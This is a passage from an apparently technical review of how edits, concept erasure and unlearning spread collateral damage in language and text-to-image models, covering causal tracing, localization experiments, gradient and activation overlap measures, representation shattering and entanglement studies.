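The first sum has $N$ terms and the second has $N(N-1)$, or 9,900 for 100 edits. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated prompt's value by 0.01. If the movements are all at right angles to each other, the second sum is zero and the total movement after 100 edits is 0.1. If they all point the same way, the total movement is 1.

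Successive erasures tend to interfere because they share a replacement. When an editor redirects the names of 100 celebrities to "person", each edit can also disturb the model's response to "person" and to every prompt that resembles it. The changes to the celebrities' own values may also point in similar directions, since they share a target. Later edits can even ruin earlier ones. After 100 erasures with some methods, a prompt for Tom Cruise, one of the erased celebrities, produced noise instead of an ordinary person.

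CEASE directly tests this explanation, because its two constraints act separately on the two sources of interference. SPEED's CLIP score on ordinary captions was 22.1, compared with 26.5 for the original model. Adding a constraint that holds "person" fixed raised the score to 26.2, and adding instead a constraint that steers new edits away from the output directions of old ones raised it to 25.5. Interference isn't the only thing that matters, because by the end of the series UCE's pictures were far worse than CEASE's, even though its measured interference on ordinary captions was slightly lower.

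It also matters whether the editor erases concepts together or one at a time. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists in one calculation, the model's CLIP score fell by only about a point. In another experiment, UCE erased 100 styles one by one, and the score on ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 14.0. The two experiments used different prompts and probably different lists of preserved concepts, so erasing the styles one by one may not account for the whole gap.

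### Newer architectures

These measurements all come from versions of Stable Diffusion between 1.4 and 2.1. Bui and colleagues found the same local pattern in version 2.1, and SEE gave almost the same scores for that version as for 1.4. But both versions have separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks.

Some erasure methods don't carry over to the newer design. *GEM* (2026), which introduces a method for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, leaves Receler out of its comparison because Receler or its existing code didn't work on those models. ESD did work, but using it required choosing which weights in FLUX's joint attention layers to train. That choice could affect how far the damage spreads, as it did when ESD-x and ESD-u erased Van Gogh. Wang and colleagues compare thirteen methods to test a proposed lower limit on the damage, and they also include FLUX.

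## The two kinds of model side by side

Edits spread in similar ways in language models and image models, but researchers have measured some of the patterns in only one of the two.

| Pattern | Language models | Image models | Measured in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage falls with distance from the target | Yes, after unlearning | Yes, after erasure | Yes |
| The edit fails to reach what follows from it | Consequences of an edited fact often stay wrong | Members of an erased class often survive, as do indirect descriptions of a target | Yes, but "what follows" means different things |
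| Seemingly unrelated items suffer | Two unlearning methods lowered accuracy at every distance | Every erasure harmed the same few weakly learned concepts | Partly: only the image experiments singled out particular items |
| Damage is asymmetric | No test | Erasing one concept can harm a second more than the reverse | No, image models only |
| The spread depends on the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

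For language models, the evidence that an edit's effect declines with distance comes entirely from unlearning, because Cohen and colleagues tested fact edits only up to two steps away, which is too short a range to show a curve.

Bui and colleagues erased concepts one at a time, so they could detect when erasing one concept damaged a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Rinberg and colleagues tested language models after unlearning hundreds of topics together, so we can't tell from their results whether unlearning anthrax damages a model's knowledge of influenza more than the reverse. Researchers could find out by unlearning 25 topics separately and testing each resulting model on the other 24.

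The choice of method affects how edits spread in both kinds of model, but it is less clear whether the reasons are the same. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) attributes differences between erasure methods to two mechanisms, steering the model away from a concept and destroying its ability to draw that concept. For unlearning in language models, Rinberg and colleagues concluded that the pattern of effects on related concepts depends on the method and not on the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) instead concludes that how well the forgetting stays confined depends on the method, the model and how the targeted knowledge is distributed.

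### Limits of the comparison

The hardest tests of a fact edit require the language model to make an inference from the new fact. Erasure in an image model removes a category without adding a fact to reason from, and an incomplete erasure misses some members of the category or some descriptions of it. In *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, MACE erased objects with 98.6% accuracy when prompts named them and 70.5% when prompts described them at length.

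Keys that lie far from the target's could explain all these failures. But language models also have difficulty combining two facts in a single pass, and this has no obvious counterpart in erasure.

Erasure looks more like fact editing when the editor chooses a replacement. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each target: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but hardly erased the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, worked best.

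Replacing the target with a close relative would do less harm because the change at every other key is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, which is small if the replacement's value is already similar to the target's. An editor who erases a concept can choose such a replacement, but one who corrects a fact has to use the correct answer.

The scores aren't comparable either. Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, whereas an image classifier rarely detects a concept in a picture that doesn't show it. Suppose both scores fall from 70% to 45%. The image model has lost 25 of every 70 recognisable pictures, or about a third. If the language model guesses at random when it can't answer a question, its score is $0.25 + 0.75k$, where $k$ is the fraction of questions it can answer without guessing. In this example, $k$ has fallen from 0.60 to 0.27, a loss of more than half. The conversion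 is linear, so it doesn't change the shape of a curve, but the same drop in score can reflect a larger loss in the language model than in the image model.

Distance between concepts is a harder problem because researchers usually measure it with something outside the edited model, such as a general-purpose text embedding or an image classifier's mistakes. Saha and colleagues used CLIP text vectors, which are more closely related to the edited model because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder.

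*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that the side effects of an edit come mainly from correlations in a language model's own latent space, which can differ from what people consider related. So when an edit harms a "seemingly unrelated" item, the two may be connected inside the model in a way that an outside measure of relatedness doesn't capture.

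*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* gives an example of such a mismatch. It finds the parameters that matter most for different texts using Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. In a test of unlearning books, the text chosen as closely related to the target shared more of its important parameters with generic English than with the target, so preserving that text would be weak evidence that an edit can spare close neighbours.

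Still, damage declined with distance in both kinds of model, so the outside measures of distance must match the models' own representations to some extent. A completely irrelevant measure would have produced flat curves.

### Models that handle both text and images

No published study appears to have used the same experimental design to measure collateral damage in both kinds of model, which would allow a direct comparison. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) also notes that the literature lacks a unified account of the mechanisms across these media.

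Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, come closest. They apply editing methods designed for language models to models that generate both text and images, then check whether the new fact appears in the images. For example, they edit a model to complete a sentence about the colour of apples with "blue", then ask it to draw an apple without mentioning a colour. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 edit subjects. About a third of the edits change a visible attribute such as colour or shape, and the rest change a relation that a picture can show, such as a location or an occupation.

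The edits transferred poorly from text to images. In the best image result, BLIP3o-4B gave the new answer in text for 76% of the edits but showed it in only 18.5% of the pictures. The text test was more lenient, because it required only the first token of the new answer. But asking the model to write out its reasoning before drawing improved accuracy for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. The edited fact was therefore available to the model more often than it appeared in the pictures. Gao and colleagues think the change is often too weak, or points in the wrong direction, by the time it reaches the part of the model that guides image generation.

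UniKE also tests propagation within images. It asks for something made from the edited object, which should inherit the object's new attribute. Its three measures cover the new answer in text, the new answer in the written reasoning and the content of the picture. None of them measures whether the edit damaged neighbouring concepts.

Other researchers have studied vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that learned facts from either written descriptions or images. Unlearning with descriptions lowered accuracy by similar amounts on descriptions and images if the model had learned from descriptions. In models that had learned from images, it mainly lowered accuracy on descriptions and left most of the accuracy on images. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026)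 introduces a benchmark for testing whether unlearning real-world knowledge transfers between text and images.

To compare the two directly, researchers could remove "horse" from a model that generates both text and images, then test how it handles donkeys in each. They could measure the distance between concepts in the model's activations. Few methods exist so far for removing a concept from such a model. *EAR* (2025) proposes one for models that generate images token by token, and notes that most concept erasure methods are for diffusion models.

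### Causal tracing

The clearest architectural difference between the two kinds of model concerns localization, the claim that a piece of knowledge sits in an identifiable part of a network. Most of the evidence comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose a layer for ROME.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the program saves every activation. In the second, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle". The third run repeats the second, except that the program restores one activation $h$ to its value from the first run. If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ with noise and $P_{*,h}(o)$ the probability after the restoration, the effect of that activation is

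$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

A large effect means that the activation carries enough information about the subject to bring back the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

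Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the technique to Stable Diffusion. They add noise to the part of the prompt that names an object, style or other attribute, restore the activations of one layer, and use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the prompt. In the U-Net, they found the knowledge spread over many layers, with different layers for different kinds of attribute. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer had a strong effect, again at the last token of the name. (Self-attention layers let the tokens of a prompt exchange information.)

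Newer image models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, locate concepts in three such models by measuring how much each word of the prompt adds to the picture at each block of layers. For word $j$ and image position $i$, this contribution is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert$$

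where $h$ runs over the parallel parts of an attention layer, $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the word, $v^h_j$ is the word's value and $W^h_o$ is an output matrix. They average over image positions, prompts and random starting points, then select the blocks with the largest contributions.

To check the selection, they give those blocks a different prompt from the rest of the model. The rest of the model gets "the Batman walking through a desert", while the selected blocks get "a character walking through a desert". If Batman disappears from the image, the selected blocks were necessary for drawing him.

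The concentration of knowledge in image models varied with both the model and the concept. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, knowledge of characters, celebrities and landmarks was more concentrated than knowledge of animals. Changing the prompt for four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style required changing it for about 12.

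Zarei and colleagues then erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α by training only five selected blocks. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to related concepts. But training any five blocks might limit the damage, simply because fewer weights change. Comparing the selected blocks with five random ones would test whether the choice of blocks matters.

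### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Language-model researchers have tested more directly whether locating knowledge helps to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. If tracing identified the best place for an edit, edits should have worked better at layers with a larger tracing effect.

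Tracing results did not predict how well edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures, including one of damage to similar subjects, so tracing doesn't identify the layer where an edit would do least harm either.

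They also tried other kinds of edit, including one that erased a fact without replacing it. Across five kinds of edit and four methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the tracing procedure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. They say that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly notes that transformers can represent the same information in many components. Image models also seem to be editable in more than one place. UCE and ESD-x erase concepts by changing the U-Net's cross-attention layers, even though tracing points to a layer in the text encoder.

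### Facts planted in known weights

To rule out the possibility that tracing finds the wrong places, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They used facts about fictitious authors and two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. First they trained all of a model's weights on the facts it should keep. Then they taught it the facts it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10% of the value vectors, which an MLP layer combines to form its output. Finally, they made the model forget those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

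Targeting the right location made no measurable difference with any of four unlearning methods. In one comparison, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retention was 0.619 in the right region and 0.625 in the wrong one. Five repetitions can't rule out a small benefit, but the average gap between regions was never more than 0.018 on this score. Lee and colleagues also tested three existing localization methods on ordinary models, and all three did worse than choosing value vectors at random.

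Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known parameters. Their localization score distinguished the right parameters from others almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But unlearning a fact where it was stored gave the better result for only 17 of 36 facts. Low-rank adapters gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so always using them would have worked far better than locating each fact.

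The best place to intervene also depends on the loss. When Qian and colleagues chose parameters separately for two closely related unlearning losses, only about 14% of the parameters chosen for either loss were chosen for both. They therefore rank parameters by the predicted effect of the actual update, using dot products of gradients like those described earlier.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of localization. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights eligible for training. This put the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights.

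Each unlearning method's score was the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen weight from the right region more than one from elsewhere, taking into account the direction of the change. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, even though the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten the email addresses well. A simple method that could change only the right weights scored 0.915. It made the model forget the addresses about as well as SimNPO did and preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

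It was also more resistant when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses by retraining the edited models on other people's details and prompting them 200 times for each forgotten person. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO was equally resistant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the methods use different losses and can change different numbers of weights.

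*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to dismiss localization. It reports that unlearning was more robust and had fewer side effects when it changed the components that look up a fact than when it changed components chosen mainly for their effect on the model's output. A localization method may therefore need to identify what a component does as well as how much it affects the output.

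### Why localization is different from entanglement

Localization concerns which part of a network holds a concept, while entanglement concerns whether other concepts use the same representations or parameters. A concept can be both localized and entangled. Suppose all of a model's knowledge of horses is in one matrix, where the donkey's share of an edit is 0.8. Editing horses in exactly that matrix will still change donkeys.

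Knowledge can also be spread out without being entangled. Suppose an edit changes $n$ layers, with $a_l$ the change to the target's value in layer $l$ and $s_l$ another concept's share of it. If we ignore how later layers transform the result, the total change to the other concept is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n} s_l\, a_l$$

If every share is zero, the other concept doesn't change, whether the edit affects one layer or fifty.

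This distinction may explain why Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Boglioni and colleagues. Lee and colleagues first trained all the weights on the facts to keep, so the region that later received the facts to forget already held other knowledge. The random region did too, and neither was safer to edit. Boglioni and colleagues put the two sets of facts in separate weights, so their method could avoid the weights that held the facts to keep. Its advantage may come from this separation as much as from finding the right location. Repeating the experiment with both sets in the same weights would test this.

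Language models recall facts in their middle layers, while Stable Diffusion depends on one layer of its text encoder, but this difference doesn't tell us which will have more collateral damage from an edit. In the text encoder, tracing pointed to the same layer for every kind of attribute that Basu and colleagues tested, so the concepts are highly localized but share a layer.

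## Tests of the shared-structure explanation in language models

Entanglement predicts that the more two items share representations inside a model, the more an edit to one changes the other. Localization makes no prediction about this collateral damage. Researchers could show that the entanglement prediction is false by finding that overlap measured before an edit doesn't predict which items change, or that removing one body of knowledge harms another just as much after the two have been separated inside the model.

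Either test has to measure the overlap independently of the damage, since otherwise "entangled" would just mean "damaged". Most of the evidence is correlational, which is weak support for a causal claim. For example, two facts about capital cities have similar wording, similar kinds of answer and similar activations, and any of these might explain why editing one affects the other.

### GradSim: comparing gradients

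Qin and colleagues represent how a model stores a fact by a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the fact's answer. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between two such gradients:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the fact to be edited, $y$ is a related fact, and $q$ and $a$ are the question and answer for each fact. In the DiCaprio example, $a_x$ is "United States" and $a_y$ is "English". The score is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

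They edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, mostly using the popular edits in RippleEdits. For each related question, they measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the correct new answer. They also sampled 50 answers to each question and counted how many contained the correct one. Edits propagated better to facts with a higher GradSim, with a Pearson correlation as high as 0.85.

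The data points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is a poor predictor within each cluster. The 0.85 is also their highest result rather than a typical one.

After the citizenship edit, both models tend to wrongly complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between a fact and its negation was very high, and the edits changed the probabilities of both almost in proportion. GradSim also helps explain why an edited model answers "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

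Edits made in one language seldom carried over to another. In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero, and most of the measured propagation was too. The negation errors occurred where GradSim was high, although the paper's abstract associates all of these failures with very low GradSim. These errors still fit the shared-structure explanation, because the edit spread to a sentence with a similar gradient even though the negation changed the correct answer.

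### Facts that should not change

If shared structure also explains collateral damage, GradSim should predict losses on facts that an edit is meant to leave unchanged. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two RippleEdits tests for such facts, preservation and relation specificity. They conclude that GradSim matters only where knowledge is supposed to change. But the weights don't mark which facts the editor wants to keep, so an edit that spreads through shared parameters should affect both the facts meant to change and those meant to stay the same.

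In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J with five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each edit, they listed facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. A new US president, for example, means a new first lady but not a new capital or currency. They compared several measures of overlap on both groups of facts. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 63% of the facts that should change and lost the right answer for 65% of those that should not.

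Before each edit, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the facts' keys and the cosine between their gradients, using only the parameters of the edited layer. They then sorted the edits into thirds by each measure. For most editors, edits with high gradient similarity propagated better, but gradient similarity was less strongly related to damage. Damage did increase with key similarity, as the model lost more of the facts it was supposed to preserve when their keys were closer to the edited key.

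Edits propagated best when keys were moderately similar. Very similar keys could make propagation worse if the facts needed different new answers, presumably because a layer can't easily return very different values for nearly identical keys.

Damage may follow key similarity more closely than gradient similarity because of how these editors work. In a single matrix, gradient similarity combines the overlap between keys with a second factor, which depends on how each answer responds to the layer's output. Qin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues calculate the second factor from the original answers. But ROME writes in a new value found by a search instead of taking a small step along the gradient of the old answer, so the direction of its change may have little to do with that factor. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

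The clearest predictor of damage was how tightly the keys of the preserved facts clustered. Most of these facts share the edit's subject, so a tight cluster probably also lies close to the edited key. Tightness and closeness to the edited key may therefore partly measure the same thing.

### CLaRE: comparing activations

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare activations instead of gradients. Their measure, CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement), uses the activation at the last token of a fact's subject. They take it from the deepest of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. For two facts $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, the score is

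$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i, j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

This is close to a measure of key overlap, because the model computes its keys from activations at the same position. It also takes up much less space than GradSim. For Llama 3, a gradient takes up about 32 gigabytes per fact, compared with 16 kilobytes for an activation.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to monitor. They then applied five editing methods and measured in two ways how much the model's output for the monitored fact changed. The first measure was the absolute change in the answer's log-probability. The second was the length of the vector of changes in the logits, the scores for all possible next tokens before the model converts them to probabilities.

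The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the five methods. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and it is 1 if pairs with higher scores always show larger changes.

| Model | Change measured in | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | answer's log-probability | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | logits | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | answer's log-probability | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
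| GPT-J | logits | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 | answer's log-probability | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |
| Llama 3 | logits | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

GradSim predicted changes to some extent in Baser and colleagues' tests, although Qin and colleagues found no such relation for facts that should stay the same. Unlike Qin and colleagues, Baser and colleagues ignore the direction of the change and include pairs of facts about unrelated subjects. The facts in the RippleEdits preservation tests are all close to the edit, so they may overlap with it to a similar degree, which would leave too little variation to detect a correlation easily.

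Below a CLaRE score of about 0.7, edits changed the monitored fact very little. Above it, the changes grew sharply but also varied more. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, yet changing Denmark's capital to London altered the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues list other exceptions that are less convincing. In one, the log-probability changed by 2.12, making the answer about eight times more or less likely. Still, a high overlap seems to make damage possible but not certain. This fits the calculation for a single layer, where a shift in the output need not change the final answer.

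Strong overlap often connects facts about different subjects. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship had an overlap score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster of such facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A benchmark that checked only other facts about Winslet would therefore miss most of the facts at risk from an edit to her citizenship.

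### How the choice of pairs affects the correlation

Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effects, measured by how much an AlphaEdit edit changed the logits. This probably raised the correlations. Most pairs of facts in their collection have CLaRE scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where edits have little effect. A random sample would consist mostly of such pairs, and their ranking would depend largely on noise.

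A standard formula for Pearson correlations gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the correlation over all pairs is $r$, and that the selected pairs have a standard deviation of effect sizes $u$ times as large. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation among the selected pairs is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $u = 2$, a correlation of 0.50 over all pairs would rise to 0.76 among the selected pairs. An observed correlation of 0.85 would correspond to 0.63 over all pairs, and an observed 0.45 to 0.24. The value of $u$ is unknown, and the formula doesn't apply exactly to rankings. Still, the calculation suggests that the selection inflates both methods' correlations but doesn't explain CLaRE's advantage over GradSim, since both were tested on the same pairs.

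Another reason the values for Llama 3 are uncertain is that Baser and colleagues found lower ones in a separate analysis, where they calculated the correlation with changes in the logits at every layer. At the layer CLaRE uses, it was between 0.62 and 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. They describe both analyses as using the same pairs and don't explain the difference.

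Across layers, the correlation was highest around those that causal tracing identifies, where these editors usually make their changes. This is consistent with the idea that overlap at the edited layer determines how far a change spreads. But all five editors belong to the same family as ROME, so the results may not carry over to methods such as RMU or ELM, which train a model over many steps.

Baser and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. It shows that one can predict much of the damage before making an edit, but it doesn't show that reducing the overlap would reduce the damage.

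### Representation shattering: distortion in an artificial world

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on an invented world, so that they knew exactly how its facts were related. The world has 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, which name the entity one, two, three or four steps away in either direction. The training text consists of walks through this world that alternate between entities and relations.

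A two-layer transformer learned 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen in training. When Nishi and colleagues projected its activations into three dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the correct order. The model had apparently learned the structure of the world as well as the individual facts.

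They then used ROME to replace correct facts with false ones. The distance of an edit is the number of steps on the ring between the old answer and the new one. To measure how much an edit disturbs the model's representations, they calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of entities, before and after the edit. If $D_\varnothing$ is the table of distances before the edit and $D_*$ the table afterwards, the distortion is

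$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distortion is 0 if every distance stays the same and 1 if every distance doubles. If two entities swap places, it is above 0 even though the overall shape is the same.

Nishi and colleagues call a large distortion "representation shattering". The table gives average results for the ring that contained the edited fact and for a second ring that the edit was not supposed to affect. Accuracy is the change in percentage points on facts from training. (The paper doesn't state whether the distortions are percentages, but this makes no difference to comparisons between them.)

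| Distance of the edit | Distortion, edited ring | Distortion, other ring | Accuracy, edited ring | Accuracy, other ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 21.9 | −67 | −67 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 26.5 | −77 | −76 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 28.7 | −78 | −78 |

The largest jump in distortion by far was between distances 1 and 2. Three newer editors, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, caused less distortion and somewhat smaller losses. With these editors, distortion also jumped between distances 1 and 2 but then stayed roughly level.

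Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered its accuracy on facts from training, by about 22 points on average with ROME. Across these edits, distortion was closely related to the loss of accuracy, with a straight-line fit accounting for about 90% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

This close fit is partly expected, because both quantities come from the model after the edit, and the model computes its answers from the activations whose distortion is measured. The fit supports the idea that edits do damage by disturbing representations, but it can't be used to predict before an edit which facts are at risk.

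Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing the distance of an edit is close to intervening on the representations, although they don't claim to have proved a causal link. But a more distant answer also requires a larger change to the value stored at the edited key, and a larger change does more damage regardless of how much the keys overlap. The experiment varied the size of the edit but not the model's entanglement.

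It also doesn't show that damage depends on how much two facts share, because the edits harmed every ring about equally. The model has only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, and every entity belongs to all three rings, so it may have been impossible to edit one fact without affecting all the others.

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3, using the months of the year, whose activations form a ring in that model too. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The correct answer here is September, and the edits replaced it with a month one, two or three places earlier. As the false month got further from the correct one, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning exam gradually fell. They found similar results with Mamba, which has a different architecture.

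The exam has little to do with the calendar, so the lower scores are evidence of widespread damage. They don't show that the distorted ring caused the damage, because a larger change to the weights may have caused both the distortion and the lower scores.

### Changing the entanglement itself

A more direct test is to change the entanglement and see whether the damage changes with it. Earlier studies of entanglement in unlearning kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied the model, using the same data and methods each time.

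Six language models, each with 254 million parameters, were trained on the English Wikipedia. The knowledge to forget came from biology articles, which make up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment served as neighbours, and the knowledge to retain came from the rest of the text.

To separate biology from the other subjects, they used Selective Gradient Masking, a training technique that other researchers had developed for removing knowledge. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. While the technique was active, training worked as follows:

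- A biology text updated only the reserved parameters.
- For a random 10% of the other texts, the program switched the reserved parameters off, so the model had to learn to do without them.
- The remaining texts updated all the parameters as usual.

The six models differed in how much of their training used this technique: none of it, or the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Wybitul and colleagues did not delete the reserved parameters after training or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

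They then checked that the technique had worked by running texts from each domain through the models, averaging the final-layer activations for each text, and measuring how far apart the resulting groups of vectors lay. One measure, the Variance Entanglement Score, compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups. By all three measures, biology became more separate from the retained subjects as the share of masked training increased. The largest change was between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into a more entangled set and a more separated set.

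Biology also moved away from the neighbouring subjects, but only about two-thirds as much. The distance between the neighbours and the retained subjects, which served as a control, grew only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retained subjects.

### The cost of forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model. One was RMU, which scrambles the activations for biology texts. Another, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), raises the prediction loss on biology while lowering it on the retained texts:

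$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\text{forget})$$

Here CE is the average cross-entropy, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting, and the subscript $w$ indicates extra weight for words that the model predicts confidently. The third method, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on the retained texts while pushing the weights $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_0$:

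$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

A method can always do less damage by removing less knowledge, so a fair comparison must hold the amount removed constant. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes the correct next token about a third less likely on average. They measured damage as the increase in loss on the other texts at that point.

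| Method | Cost to retained subjects, most entangled model compared with the most separated ones | Cost to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high | higher, but the differences are within the error |

The results were clearest for WGA, where the amounts of damage fell into the same two groups as the entanglement measurements. For WDR, the standard errors overlapped even on the retained subjects. The model with 20% masked training was an exception with RMU, since it did about as well as the more separated models. RMU also did about a hundredth as much damage as WDR on the retained subjects, so a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

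WDR may show a weaker effect because nothing in its loss is specific to biology. It changes all the weights and relies on further training to restore performance on the retained subjects, so the overlap between those subjects and biology may matter less.

The results for the neighbouring subjects fit the explanation less closely. Biology separated less from them than from the retained subjects, so the damage to them should have fallen less, but with WGA it fell about fourfold for both groups. The estimates are probably too rough to conclude much from this mismatch.

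### What else the training may have changed

This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because differences in the data or the unlearning method can't explain the result. However, Wybitul and colleagues point out that masked training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

Masked training makes biology more localized as well as more separate, because it confines what the model learns about biology to a few reserved parameters. The models were also trained to predict other texts with those parameters switched off, so they may have become robust to damage to them. Finally, the models had different losses before unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues measure each model's change from its own initial loss, but the same increase might be easier to produce in a model that had learned less biology.

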